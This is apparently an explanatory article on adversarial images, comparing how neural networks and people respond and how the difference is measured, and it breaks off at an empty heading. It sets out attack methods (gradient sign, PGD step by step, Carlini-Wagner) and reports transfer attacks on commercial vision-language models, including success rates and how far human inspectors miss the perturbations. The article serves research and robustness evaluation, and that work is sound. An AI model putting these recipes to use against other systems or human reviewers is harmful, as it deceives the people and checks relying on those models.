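# Images that neural networks and people see differently, and how the difference is measured

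## What it means for an image to divide a network from a human observer

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of categories. Since 2012 the best classifiers have been deep neural networks, which learn to sort pictures from labelled examples. For years the standard test was the ImageNet challenge, which had 1,000 categories and counted an answer as correct if the right category was among the classifier's top five guesses. Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, report that the winning error rate fell from 25.8% in 2011 to 16.4% in 2012, when a deep network first won, and that later networks brought it under 1%.

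Scores like these led some vision scientists to propose such networks as models of how people recognise objects. Certain images are a problem for that proposal. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, changed pictures so slightly that people could hardly see the difference, and a network misclassified them. The same change could also mislead a second network trained on different pictures. Researchers have since made images that do the opposite, changing what people see without changing a network's response, as well as images that produce several other kinds of mismatch. Comparing these kinds requires understanding what a network computes and how an experimenter can get a comparable answer from a person.

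### The classifier as a function

A colour photograph is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. At a common input size of 224 by 224 pixels, that makes 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, usually scaled to run from 0 (off) to 1 (full). *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) writes the classifier as a function F(x) = y, where x is the list of pixel values and y is a list with one number per category. The numbers in y lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so they can be treated as probabilities, and the category with the largest one is the network's answer. This literature calls that largest probability the network's "confidence", although the network may not be right that often.

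Between x and y sits a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers coming in by a table of weights, adds constants, and passes the results through a simple nonlinear function (a common one replaces every negative number with zero). The numbers that come out are the layer's activations. The last layer produces one raw score per category, z₁, z₂ and so on, which engineers call logits, and a final step known as softmax turns these into probabilities:

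yᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₘ))

AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet competition, has more than 650,000 units (the elements that each output one activation) and about 60 million weights and constants. In a network like this, with its layers in a simple sequence, each layer receives only the activations of the layer before it. If two images produce identical activations at some layer, the network must therefore give them the same answer, however different they look to a person.

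### Following a gradient on the image

During training, the images stay fixed and the weights change. An algorithm measures the error in the network's output, calculates the rate at which that error changes with each weight, and adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces it. The list of these rates is called the gradient.

To make images that networks and people see differently, researchers freeze the network's weights and calculate how a small change in each pixel value would affect the error. The result is a gradient with 150,528 entries, one for each value in the picture. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) points out that backpropagation, which is already used in training, computes this gradient efficiently.

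Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, give a typical recipe. Start with a photograph x and a change δ, and repeat:

δ ← Proj(δ + η · ∇L(F(x + δ), label))

L is the error, which grows as the probability of the correct label shrinks; ∇L is its gradient with respect to the picture, and η is the step size. "Proj" pulls δ back whenever it exceeds a limit that the experimenter set beforehand, called the pixel budget and usually written ε (epsilon). Gaziv and colleagues ran between 200 and 2,000 such steps per image, depending on the budget. To push the picture towards a chosen category instead, they replaced the label with that category and took steps that reduced L. An adversarial perturbation is a change computed from a network in this way to alter the network's answer within a set budget.

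These methods don't work directly on a person. Wichmann and Geirhos note that human responses are noisy, depend on what the person saw just before, and come without gradients. Researchers have therefore mostly computed images from networks and then shown them to people. Failing to find an image that misleads people is weaker evidence that none exists than failing to find one that misleads a network, because nobody could use the same tools to search for it.

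### How people take the same test

Asking people "what is this?" produces answers that are hard to score, because one person may write "dog" and another "German shepherd". Experimenters mostly use a forced choice, a task in which the observer must pick from a fixed set of answers and can't reply "don't know". Guessing then has a known success rate, called the chance level, which is 50% with two equally likely answers, about 11% with nine and 6.25% with sixteen.

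Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, compared human observers with neural networks in the laboratory. Each trial lasted 2.2 seconds. The observer looked at a small square in the centre of the screen for 300 milliseconds, saw the picture for 200 and a patch of noise for 200, then had 1,500 to click on one of sixteen everyday categories, such as dog, chair or truck. Failing to click in time, which happened in about 2% of trials, counted as an error. The networks had learned ImageNet's 1,000 categories, more than a hundred of which are dog breeds. To make the networks' answers comparable with people's, the experimenters added up the probabilities of the ImageNet categories within each everyday category and took the everyday category with the largest sum as the network's answer.

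Experiments show people the image only briefly because one glance is the closest human equivalent to the single pass in which most classifiers of this kind process a picture. The eyes jump to a new spot about every 200 to 250 milliseconds. Brief viewing lowers people's performance only a little when the task is to name an object. In *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* (2014), human performance at 100 milliseconds was 92% of its level at two seconds. A short glance affects subtler judgements more. The 54 online participants in *Can Deep Learning Recognize Subtle Human Activities?* (2020) made two-way choices about whether people in photographs were, for example, drinking or reading. They were right 72% to 80% of the time at 50 milliseconds, depending on the activity, and more than 90% of the time at 800 milliseconds.

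The patch of noise is a mask. Without one, the brain can keep processing a picture after the screen goes blank, and later visual areas can send signals back to earlier ones. *Deep Networks Can Resemble Human Feed-forward Vision in Invariant Object Recognition* (2015) describes the interruption theory, according to which a new stimulus stops the processing of the old one before this feedback can act. Its experiment showed an object for 25 milliseconds, a blank screen for another 25, and then a mask. Feedback takes roughly 80 to 120 milliseconds to reach the earliest areas of the visual cortex, so the mask should appear before it arrives. It is uncertain how completely the mask blocks feedback, and Geirhos and colleagues claim only that it minimises the influence of feedback as far as this sort of experiment can.

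Some experiments use no mask, and some set no time limit. Gaziv and colleagues showed each picture for 200 milliseconds without a mask and offered nine answers. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, tested both brief and unlimited viewing. In one experiment, people saw a picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a burst of masks, and chose between two categories. In others, they looked for as long as they liked at two versions of the same photograph and chose which was more like, for example, a cat. This question may have no correct answer, as when both versions show an omelette. The score is therefore how often people choose the version that the perturbation was meant to favour.

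Most experiments repeat the task at several strengths of the stimulus: more and more noise, or a larger and larger pixel budget. The curve that relates responses to strength is the psychometric function. For accuracy it often has the form

P(correct) = γ + (1 − γ − λ) · S(strength)

where S is an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1 as the picture gets clearer, γ is the chance level and λ is the lapse rate, the share of trials on which the observer's attention slips. With no lapses, the halfway point of the curve lies at 75% correct in a two-way task and at 53% in a sixteen-way task. A bare "60% correct" is thus close to guessing in the first and rather good in the second. To estimate lapses, Gaziv and colleagues mixed in trials with nothing harder than a blue circle or triangle, and corrected each person's results accordingly.

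### Four ways to come apart

With both sides answering the same question, a mismatch can take several forms.

- The network's answer changes and people's does not, which is excess sensitivity: a standard network, ResNet-50, relabels a photograph of bananas as a crocodile after no pixel value has moved by more than 1% of its range, and Wichmann and Geirhos conjecture that no change so small could make a person do the same.
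- People's answer changes and the network's does not, which is excess invariance: a model metamer is an image that produces nearly the same activations as a natural photograph at some chosen layer, and when that layer sits late in the network, people no longer take the two images for equivalent.
- The network is confident where people see nothing: *On the Origin of Deep Learning* (2017) describes meaningless patterns, usually known as fooling images, that a network assigns to a category with high confidence.
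- Two networks give incompatible answers, so that people can agree with at most one: a controversial stimulus might be a scrawl that one digit-reading network labels 3 and another labels 7.

The first two are claims about a pair of images, an original and an altered version, so a single image can't show either. A fooling image needs no original. A controversial stimulus needs a second network, and it can be evidence against one of the networks even if nobody knows in advance how people will respond.

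The categories overlap. For example, a late-layer metamer of a dog photograph can look like coloured static to people while the network still assigns a high probability to "dog". That image shows excess invariance when compared with the photograph, and it is also a fooling image on its own. The two categories differ in how the researcher makes the image and what they compare it with.

Forced choice also makes responses to fooling images harder to interpret. Softmax probabilities must add up to 1, so a classifier with no category for "nothing" has to pick a label even for static, though its high confidence is surprising. A person given sixteen buttons and no "none of these" option also has to pick something, so the choice alone doesn't show whether they saw anything in the image. That requires other evidence, such as whether people's choices are spread out as guesses would be.

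### The human-model gap

The human-model gap is the difference between a network's score and people's score on the same images and task. The score may be accuracy or the share of answers that matched a perturbation's intended direction, but both must be scored the same way. On images with heavy random noise, people in the sixteen-way task still got 50% to 60% right at a level where every tested network was at or near chance (6.25%), a gap of about 44 to 54 percentage points. For very small perturbations, Veerabadran and colleagues report that people's two-way choices followed the perturbation on 52% of trials and a network's on 85.3%, with chance at 50%. The gap is about 33 points, and people were 2 points above chance.

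It is hard to give a network and a person the same task. A network choosing among 1,000 categories has more ways to be wrong than a person choosing among sixteen, which is why its probabilities are summed. The source of the images also matters. If a researcher computes a perturbation from one network and then tests the same network (a white-box test), the image fits that network's weights exactly, but no human observer is shown an image fitted to them in that way. Comparing people with a network that played no part in making the image is fairer, because both measurements are then transfer tests. The 85.3% above comes from such a network. The gap is a difference between totals, so it can be zero even when people and the network fail on entirely different images.

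### How large is a change?

Every claim that a perturbation is "small" depends on a norm, a rule that turns the list of pixel changes into one number. One common norm, L-infinity, is the largest change to any single value. The other common norm, L2, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is ordinary straight-line distance. If a picture had only two values and they changed by 0.3 and 0.4, the L-infinity size would be 0.4 and the L2 size would be √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5.

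If all 150,528 values in a picture change by the same amount a, the L2 size of the change is a × √150,528, or about 388 × a. Dividing an L2 size by 388 therefore gives the root mean square change per value, a kind of average that weights large changes more heavily. Multiplying that by 255 converts it to grey levels, the steps in which an ordinary image file stores brightness.

| Budget | Change per value, in grey levels (of 255) | L2 size |
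|---|---|---|
| L2 of 3 | about 2 on average | 3 |
| L-infinity of 0.01 | at most 2.55 | at most 3.9 |
| L-infinity of 8/255 | at most 8 | at most about 12 |
| L2 of 30 | about 20 on average (0.077 on the 0–1 scale) | 30 |

Papers use different units, which causes confusion. Wichmann and Geirhos give their banana budget as 0.01 on the 0–1 scale, while Veerabadran and colleagues write ε = 2 for two grey levels out of 255, which is 0.008 on the 0–1 scale. The lower limit is one grey level. Goodfellow and colleagues reason that because an 8-bit file discards anything finer than 1/255, there is no good reason for a classifier's answer to change when every value moves by less than that. The greatest possible L2 distance between two pictures of this size is 388, and Gaziv and colleagues found a typical distance of about 130 between ImageNet photographs. They set the upper limit for a "low" budget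 at 30 because, by their estimate, people tolerate random noise up to about that size.

A norm measures how much the numbers in an image file change, which doesn't always match how different the picture looks to a person. Two changes with the same L2 size of 30 can look very different. Brightening a whole photograph evenly by 20 grey levels would look to most people like a slightly different exposure. Turning 300 black pixels white, in a block of about 17 by 17, may make a bird hard to name if the block covers its head. L-infinity distinguishes these two changes (0.077 against 1), but it gives the even brightening the same size as a random speckle that moves each value up or down by 20 levels. Carlini and Wagner, who use these norms throughout, say that none of them measures human perceptual similarity perfectly.

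A norm also does not depend on how large the picture appears to the viewer. Geirhos and colleagues showed images 256 pixels wide across 3 degrees of the visual field, while Veerabadran and colleagues, in their timed experiment, showed images of the same pixel width across 14.2 degrees. One pixel of speckle looked nearly five times as wide in the second experiment, although its L2 and L-infinity norms are the same in both.

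## Small perturbations that change a network's answer

Szegedy and colleagues made barely visible changes to photographs that led AlexNet to label every altered example in their figure "ostrich", whatever the photograph showed. Across 64 such pictures, the change averaged 0.0065 per pixel value on the 0–1 scale, or less than two grey levels. Researchers first described excess sensitivity in this form.

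Random changes of that size do almost nothing. Szegedy and colleagues tested a classifier on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits measuring 28 by 28 pixels. It still got half its answers right when random noise made the digits hardly readable, but none right after computed changes about a sixteenth as large. The effect therefore depends on the direction in which the image's 784 (or 150,528) numbers change, and finding a direction that causes errors is an optimisation problem.

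### Any wrong answer, or a chosen one

In the untargeted version of the problem, any wrong answer will do. The researcher looks for the change δ that makes the error as large as possible:

maximise L(F(x + δ), correct label), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and every value of x + δ between 0 and 1

The double bars stand for the norm the researcher has chosen, and the second condition keeps the result a valid picture. L is usually the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the label. L is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01.

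In the targeted version, the researcher picks the wrong answer in advance:

minimise L(F(x + δ), target label), under the same two conditions

An untargeted perturbation of an ImageNet image may only change the network's answer from one breed of terrier to another, a mistake many people would make too. A targeted perturbation gives a more specific prediction to test on people, because the target is the wrong answer they should drift towards. Some targets are also harder to reach than others. When Carlini and Wagner looked for the smallest change that would turn one MNIST digit into another, the average L2 size was about 2 for each digit's easiest target and about 6 for its hardest.

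The budget ε has to stay well below the level at which fooling a classifier becomes trivial. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) that anyone allowed to change each pixel value by more than 0.5 can turn every picture into the same uniform grey, so that no classifier or person could tell them apart.

### One gradient step, then many

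Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the cheapest way to attack the untargeted problem under an L-infinity budget. Their fast gradient sign method calculates the gradient of the error once and keeps only the sign of each entry:

δ = ε · sign(∇L)

Every pixel value moves by the full ε, up where that raises the error and down where it doesn't. On MNIST, with ε = 0.25, this single step gave a classifier with no hidden layers an error rate of 99.9%. A deeper network got 89.4% of the altered digits wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%. MNIST digits are almost pure black and white, and Goodfellow and colleagues say that people read them without difficulty even after this change. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, a step of 0.1 produced an error rate of 87%.

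One step works best if the gradient stays much the same all the way to the edge of the budget. Often it bends, so it pays to take smaller steps and recalculate. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, does this. Gaziv and colleagues' recipe belongs to the same family, and the version that Mądry and colleagues made standard for L-infinity budgets runs as follows:

1. Choose a budget ε, a step size α smaller than ε, and a number of steps.
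2. Start from the original picture plus random noise, with no value more than ε from where it was.
3. Calculate the gradient of the error at the current picture, not at the original.
4. Move every pixel value by α in the direction of its gradient's sign (or against it, using the target label, if the perturbation is targeted).
5. Pull any value that has strayed more than ε from the original back to that limit, and any value below 0 or above 1 back into range.
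6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the steps run out.
7. If time allows, start again from fresh noise and keep the result with the largest error.

For example, a pixel might have a value of 100 grey levels, with a budget of 8 and a step size of 2. If the noise starts it at 103 and the gradient keeps pointing up, the value goes to 105, then 107, then 109, which step 5 cuts back to 108.

The error is a bumpy function of the picture, so a search like this could easily get stuck on a low peak. To see how often that happens, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test pictures. The runs ended in many different places but reached similar errors, with no outliers. They therefore conjecture that no other method relying on gradients alone will do much better than PGD. They admit that an isolated higher peak could exist that gradient methods wouldn't find.

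### Looking for the smallest change

PGD fixes the size of the change and asks how much damage it can do. The older formulation, which Szegedy and colleagues used, fixes the damage and asks how small the change can be:

minimise ‖δ‖₂, subject to the network's answer for x + δ being the target

The condition on the answer is awkward because it either holds or fails, and so gives a gradient-based search nothing to follow. Szegedy and colleagues replaced it with a penalty, and Carlini and Wagner later refined the idea:

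minimise ‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ), where f = max(largest other score − target's score, 0)

The scores here are the logits. The penalty f is positive while some other category has a higher logit than the target, and falls to zero when the target's logit matches the highest of the others. The constant c sets how much weight the search gives to reaching the target relative to keeping the change small. If c is too small, the search leaves the picture unchanged, and if it is too large, the search settles on the first change that works, however big. Carlini and Wagner tried values of c by repeated halving and kept the smallest that succeeded. Of the seven penalties they compared, the best found changes about a third the size of those found by the worst.

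DeepFool, another method of this type, treats the network as if it were linear and calculates the smallest change to the image that would produce a different answer. It applies that change, then recalculates from the new image.

The two formulations give different measurements. A fixed budget gives the percentage of pictures that the network still classifies correctly. The minimum-size search gives a distance for each picture, which is sometimes tiny. Carlini and Wagner made Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier of the time, give wrong answers by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, a change of one grey level.

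### How many small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues explained all this with a piece of arithmetic. Suppose a classifier computes a score by multiplying each pixel value by a weight and adding up the results, which mathematicians write as w·x. Adding a change δ to the picture moves the score by w·δ. If no value may move by more than ε, the largest possible rise comes from moving each value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign:

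w · (x + ε sign(w)) = w·x + ε (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

If a score weights three pixel values by 2, −1 and 0.5, and each value can change by at most ε = 0.01, the change that raises the score most is (+0.01, −0.01, +0.01). The increase is 0.01 × (2 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.035, which is negligible.

For a picture with 150,528 values and weights with an average size of 0.01, the same budget raises the score by 0.01 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 15. If the score is used to choose between two categories, a rise from −5 to +10 takes the probability of the wrong category from under 1% to over 99.99%, although no pixel value changes by more than three grey levels. An MNIST digit has only 784 values, so with weights of the same average size its score would rise by less than 0.08.

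Random noise of the same size is harmless because most of its contributions to the sum cancel. If each value moves up or down by 0.01 at random and every weight has size 0.01, the typical shift is 0.01 × 0.01 × √150,528, or about 0.04. The computed change produces a shift 388 times as large.

In a linear classifier, the gradient sign step is the exact optimum. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell 3s from 7s, and this step raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. The result counted against the earlier suspicion that adversarial perturbations come from the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks, since a linear classifier had the same weakness. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described the linear explanation as the generally accepted one.

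This explanation is incomplete, partly because the shift grows in proportion to the number of pixels only if the average size of the weights stays the same. Suppose someone enlarges a picture by copying each pixel into a block of four and gives each copy a quarter of the original weight. The score doesn't change, and neither does the largest shift that changing each pixel by up to ε can produce. High resolution therefore isn't enough to make a classifier fragile unless the weights also stay large as the number of pixels grows.

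Another gap in the linear explanation is that deep networks aren't linear. Networks that use the common "replace negatives with zero" function are linear in pieces, with a bend wherever two pieces meet. If the linear explanation held literally, a picture and its perturbed version would lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) worked out the pieces along straight lines through the space of pictures and found that the two lie on different ones. It also found more bends in the gradient sign direction than in random directions, and concluded that this falsifies the assumption behind the explanation.

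That conclusion seems a little strong. Carlini and Wagner tracked the target's raw score along the straight line from each original to its perturbed version, for 1,000 pictures each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and found that it rose almost linearly (a correlation above 0.9). A path can have many slight bends and still climb steadily, so both results can be right, and the adding-up argument requires only a steady climb. The argument does fail when larger perturbations are allowed. Mądry and colleagues found successful perturbations that pointed against the gradient at the original picture, which could not happen with a linear classifier.

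The linear argument doesn't explain why people would be less sensitive than networks, which is its more serious omission for a comparison with people. It applies to any system that adds up many weighted inputs, and nerve cells do something similar. One proposed explanation is that networks rely on patterns that predict the label but that people don't use. The linear argument doesn't address whether this is true.

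### Training on perturbed pictures

Training a network on perturbed images can reduce the errors they cause. Goodfellow and colleagues added gradient sign examples to the training of an MNIST network and cut its error rate on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size barely helped, presumably because the noise seldom points in a harmful direction.

Mądry and colleagues turned the practice into a single problem with two layers:

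choose weights that minimise the average, over training pictures, of the largest L(F(x + δ), correct label) that any δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε can produce

The inner part is the untargeted attack, and the outer part is ordinary training on the attacked pictures. In practice, the algorithm runs PGD on each batch of pictures and then adjusts the weights, so every update requires several extra gradient calculations. The result is an adversarially trained network. Gaziv and colleagues used networks of this kind to compute the pictures they showed to people.

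The results of training on perturbed pictures depend on the strength of the attack used and the size of the network. At a budget of 8 grey levels on CIFAR-10, networks trained only on single gradient sign steps learned to handle those steps but had no resistance to PGD. Small networks trained against PGD assigned every picture to one category. Training against PGD also lowered a large network's accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures from 95.2% to 87.3%.

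### Testing on a different observer

All the attacks described so far are white-box, aimed at the same network that produced them. In an early test of whether perturbations transfer between networks, Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training digits into two halves and trained a network of the same design on each. Perturbations that always fooled the first network fooled the second only 5.9% of the time, compared with 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. When the researchers enlarged the perturbations from a root mean square size of about 0.06 to 0.1, the second network's error rate rose to 43%, while noise of that size produced an error rate of 2.7%.

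A third network had a different design but was trained on the same half of the digits as the first. It misclassified 26% of the original perturbed digits and 98% of the stretched ones. In this experiment, perturbations transferred better between networks that shared training pictures than between networks that shared a design.

Goodfellow and colleagues suggest that perturbations made for one network also fool others because networks trained on the same task end up with similar weights, and all of them resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data. As evidence, they show that different classifiers often make the same mistake. When a deep network and a simple linear classifier both misread a perturbed digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. The figure was 54.3% for the deep network and a third type of classifier, which responds strongly only to pictures close to a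 stored pattern. They accept that linearity doesn't explain every shared error.

Transfer matters here because every experiment on people is a transfer test: people offer no gradients, and nobody can make up for that by asking one person to judge a picture millions of times. It would be useful to know how much a transfer test misses, and Mądry and colleagues supply a measurement for a network. They took one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network and attacked it, at a budget of 8 grey levels, with PGD perturbations from different sources:

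| Where the perturbation came from | The network's accuracy |
|---|---|
| No perturbation | 87.3% |
| A copy with ordinary training | 86.0% |
| An independent copy, also adversarially trained | 64.2% |
| The network itself, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| The network itself, 20 steps | 45.8% |

An experimenter who computed perturbations from only the ordinary copy would have lowered the network's accuracy by about one percentage point and might have concluded that it was immune. Yet other perturbations within the same size limit made it wrong more often than right. Like the network in the second row, a person who is unaffected by perturbations computed from a standard network might still be fooled by others of the same size.

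A positive result is more informative than a negative one. If a perturbation computed from networks alone shifts people's answers in the intended direction, the most likely explanation is that people and networks share some sensitivity, because the perturbation was not fitted to people. To make a positive result more likely, Veerabadran and colleagues computed the perturbations for their timed experiment from several networks at once, since a change that works on all of them is less likely to depend on a quirk of one.

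### Robustness in 2025 and 2026

Researchers measure a network's resistance as robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that it still labels correctly after an attack that may change each picture only within a stated limit. The figure depends on the attack as much as on the network, and early claims of resistance were too high because they rested on weaker attacks. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened probabilities of a first, cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's later attacks succeeded against it every time.

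Researchers responded by standardizing the attack. The public leaderboard *RobustBench* tests networks with AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks that includes white-box attacks and attacks that don't use gradients or weights. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as the standard tool. A weaker attack can rank networks in the wrong order. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), one ImageNet network was more accurate than another under PGD (48.4% versus 46.0%) but less accurate under AutoAttack (42.4% versus 43.1%).

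*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reported a record accuracy of about 74% on CIFAR-10 with an attack budget of 8 grey levels, 3 percentage points above the previous record of 70.7%. A later network may have passed it. In a small study in the same paper, people labelled attacked pictures and got about 90% right. The paper attributes the remaining 10% to pictures that the attack had altered so much that the original label no longer fitted. If that is right, a network that scored 100% would be giving some wrong answers, and the gap between networks and people is about 16 points. The comparison isn't exact, because AutoAttack can use a network's gradients but had none from the people. The paper estimates that closing the gap with current methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the top GPUs of the time.

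ImageNet is harder, even when the perturbation limit is halved. *VanillaBench* (2026) compared 30 robust networks at a limit of 4 grey levels. Their accuracy ranged from 26% to 64% under attack and from 50% to 84% on unaltered pictures. Even the most robust network misclassified more than a third of the pictures under attack, including those it would have got wrong anyway.

These are all classifiers with a fixed list of categories. Many current systems are vision-language models, which take pictures and text together and reply in words. They were trained on far more varied pictures than ImageNet holds, but small perturbations can still change their answers. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) computed perturbations from other, openly available networks and tried them on commercial models whose weights they couldn't see. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*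 reports success rates of 60% on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 61% on its GPT-6.1 Sol and 97% on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5.

The researchers used their own measure of success, so these rates aren't directly comparable with robust accuracy. An earlier method succeeded only 40% of the time on each of the two OpenAI models, and a better attack on the same models raised that to about 60%, so the remaining 40% doesn't mean the models resist 40% of possible attacks. All of these are transfer results, and an attacker with access to the weights might succeed more often.

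## Whether people can see the perturbations

Researchers who attack image classifiers often call their perturbations imperceptible. The word can stand for any of three claims, and each needs its own experiment:

- **Indistinguishable:** people who see the original and the altered image side by side can't tell them apart.
- **Undetectable:** people who see a single image can't tell whether someone has altered it.
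- **Label-preserving:** people may notice the alteration, but they still name the same object.

An altered image that people can't distinguish from its original will normally also keep its label and look unaltered on its own, but the reverse isn't true. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) shows a photograph of a green lizard to which an attack has added prominent, unrealistic red colouring. The alteration preserves the label, because the animal is still plainly a lizard, but anyone who saw the two versions together would spot the difference. An evenly brightened photograph may look unaltered on its own and still look different next to the original.

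A perturbation can be easy to see and still count as a case of excess sensitivity, which requires only that the alteration preserve the image's label. Someone trying to get an altered image past a human inspector needs the alteration to be undetectable when the image is viewed alone. The image usually doesn't need to be indistinguishable from the original, because the inspector rarely has the original for comparison. Whether small perturbations also change the names people give to images is a separate question.

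### Separating sight from caution

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether people could detect their attack on commercial vision-language models, described in the previous section. Participants saw 50 images in random order, 25 of them altered, and labelled each one "perturbed" or "clean". They flagged 42% of the altered images when the perturbation budget was 16 grey levels, and 27.4% when it was 8. Zhao and colleagues conclude that 58% of the altered images pass a human check at the larger budget, even when people know to look for perturbations.

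The hit rate is the share of altered images that people call "perturbed". It depends both on how well they see the perturbation and on how sure they want to be before they give that answer. The false-alarm rate, the share of clean images that people call "perturbed", helps to separate the two. Here it was only 2% at the larger budget, so the participants were very cautious about calling an image perturbed.

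Signal detection theory combines both rates into a measure of sensitivity called d′ ("d-prime"). It assumes that every image gives the viewer some impression of oddness, which varies from image to image and from moment to moment. The impressions from clean images form a bell curve, and those from altered images form a second curve of the same width, further up the scale. The viewer says "perturbed" whenever the impression passes a personal cut-off. The distance between the two curves, in standard deviations, is

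d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A d′ of 0 means that the viewer can't separate altered images from clean ones at all. For the two budgets:

- At 16 grey levels, z(0.42) − z(0.02) = −0.20 + 2.05 = 1.85.
- At 8 grey levels, with 6.9% false alarms, z(0.274) − z(0.069) = −0.60 + 1.48 = 0.88.

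A viewer with a d′ of 1.85 and a cut-off halfway between the two curves would flag 82% of the altered images and 18% of the clean ones. The hit rate would almost double even though the viewer was no better at telling the images apart. Much of the 58% that "passed" therefore did so because people were cautious about flagging images. The calculation is rough, since the rates are averages over ten groups of users and d′ is sensitive to small changes in very low false-alarm rates. If people had flagged 4% of the clean images instead of 2%, d′ would have been 1.55.

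A detection threshold is the size of perturbation at which a viewer reaches a chosen level of performance, often a d′ of 1, or 75% correct in a two-way choice. If d′ rises steadily between the two budgets, the threshold for this attack is about 9 grey levels. The threshold could be different for another attack or another set of photographs.

The budget also limits how well the attack works. The success rates of 60% and more in the previous section came from a budget of 16 grey levels. When Zhao and colleagues compared budgets in another run, their attack succeeded on GPT-6 Astra 68% of the time at 16 grey levels, 44% at 8 and 13% at 4. The most effective version against that model was therefore also the easiest for people to see. Against Grok 4.7, another commercial model, the attack still succeeded 57% of the time at a budget of 4.

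### The same budget in different experiments

Other experiments at the same budgets have given very different percentages. The largest of these surveys, reported in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (Redgrave and Czajka, 2025), recruited 330 people online. Each person saw 50 pictures of birds, one at a time, and judged whether each was perturbed. The pictures were made from ten photographs, each shown in its original form and with perturbations at budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8 grey levels. People almost always missed the smallest perturbations. They flagged a majority of the altered pictures at 4 grey levels and over 80% at 8, about three times the share in Zhao and colleagues' test.

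In *An h-Space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-Shot Personalization*, Xu, Kamath and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could see perturbations when comparing pictures side by side. The perturbations are meant to stop an image generator from learning a person's face from a few photographs, but the researchers compute them with the same kind of gradient steps and L-infinity limits used in attacks on classifiers. For each of three limits, 26 volunteers saw 30 pairs of faces and said which picture was perturbed, or that both were the same. They were right 35% of the time at a limit of 4 grey levels, 60.8% at 8 and 88.3% at 16.

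In another paired test, *IAP* (Dutta and Zhang, 2025) restricted the perturbation to a square patch covering 14% of the picture. The 28 participants all had a background in machine learning, and most already knew about adversarial examples. When the patch could change each pixel value by up to 16 grey levels, they picked out the altered picture 94.5% of the time.

| Study | Task | Participants | 4 levels | 8 levels | 16 levels |
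|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redgrave and Czajka | Flag single images | 330 | over 50% | over 80% | not tested |
| Zhao and colleagues | Flag single images | 10 groups | not tested | 27.4% | 42% |
| Xu and colleagues | Find the altered image in a pair | 26 | 35% | 60.8% | 88.3% |
| Dutta and Zhang | Find the altered image in a pair (patch only) | 28 | not tested | not tested | 94.5% |

Much of the gap between 42% and 88% at a budget of 16 could come from the task. Someone looking at a pair can compare two impressions and choose the odder one. If each impression varies with a standard deviation of 1, the difference between them varies with a standard deviation of √2, so the probability of choosing correctly is

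P(correct) = Φ(d′ / √2)

where Φ undoes z and turns a position on the normal curve back into a proportion. Putting in the d′ values from Zhao and colleagues' single-image test gives 90% at 16 grey levels and 73% at 8. Xu and colleagues' volunteers scored 88% and 61%. The pictures and the attacks were different, so the close match at 16 is partly luck, but 42% in one task and 88% in the other can describe almost the same visibility. At 8 the volunteers did worse than the formula predicts, perhaps because they could answer "both the same", which always counted as an error. The formula may even understate the advantage of a pair. With the original on the screen, the viewer no longer has to wonder whether an odd texture was in the photograph all along.

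The gap between the two single-image studies is harder to explain. Differences in how readily people answered "perturbed" probably account for some of it. Half of Zhao and colleagues' images were clean, but only a fifth of Redgrave and Czajka's were, which may have made people in the second study readier to give that answer. The difference would have to be large to explain the whole gap, because a viewer with a d′ of 0.88 who flagged 80% of the altered pictures would also flag about 48% of the clean ones. Redgrave and Czajka show their false-alarm rate only in a chart and don't calculate d′. With a hit rate of 80%, d′ would be 1.7 if people flagged 20% of the clean pictures and 1.1 if they flagged 40%.

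Their participants also saw every bird five times in one session. Someone who remembered a cleaner version could compare the two from memory, which makes the task partly a side-by-side test. Before starting, participants had seen an example at 8 grey levels next to an unaltered picture, so they knew what to look for. These differences could account for much of the gap, but there is no way to tell how much of the rest comes from the photographs and how much from the attacks.

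### When people fail to notice

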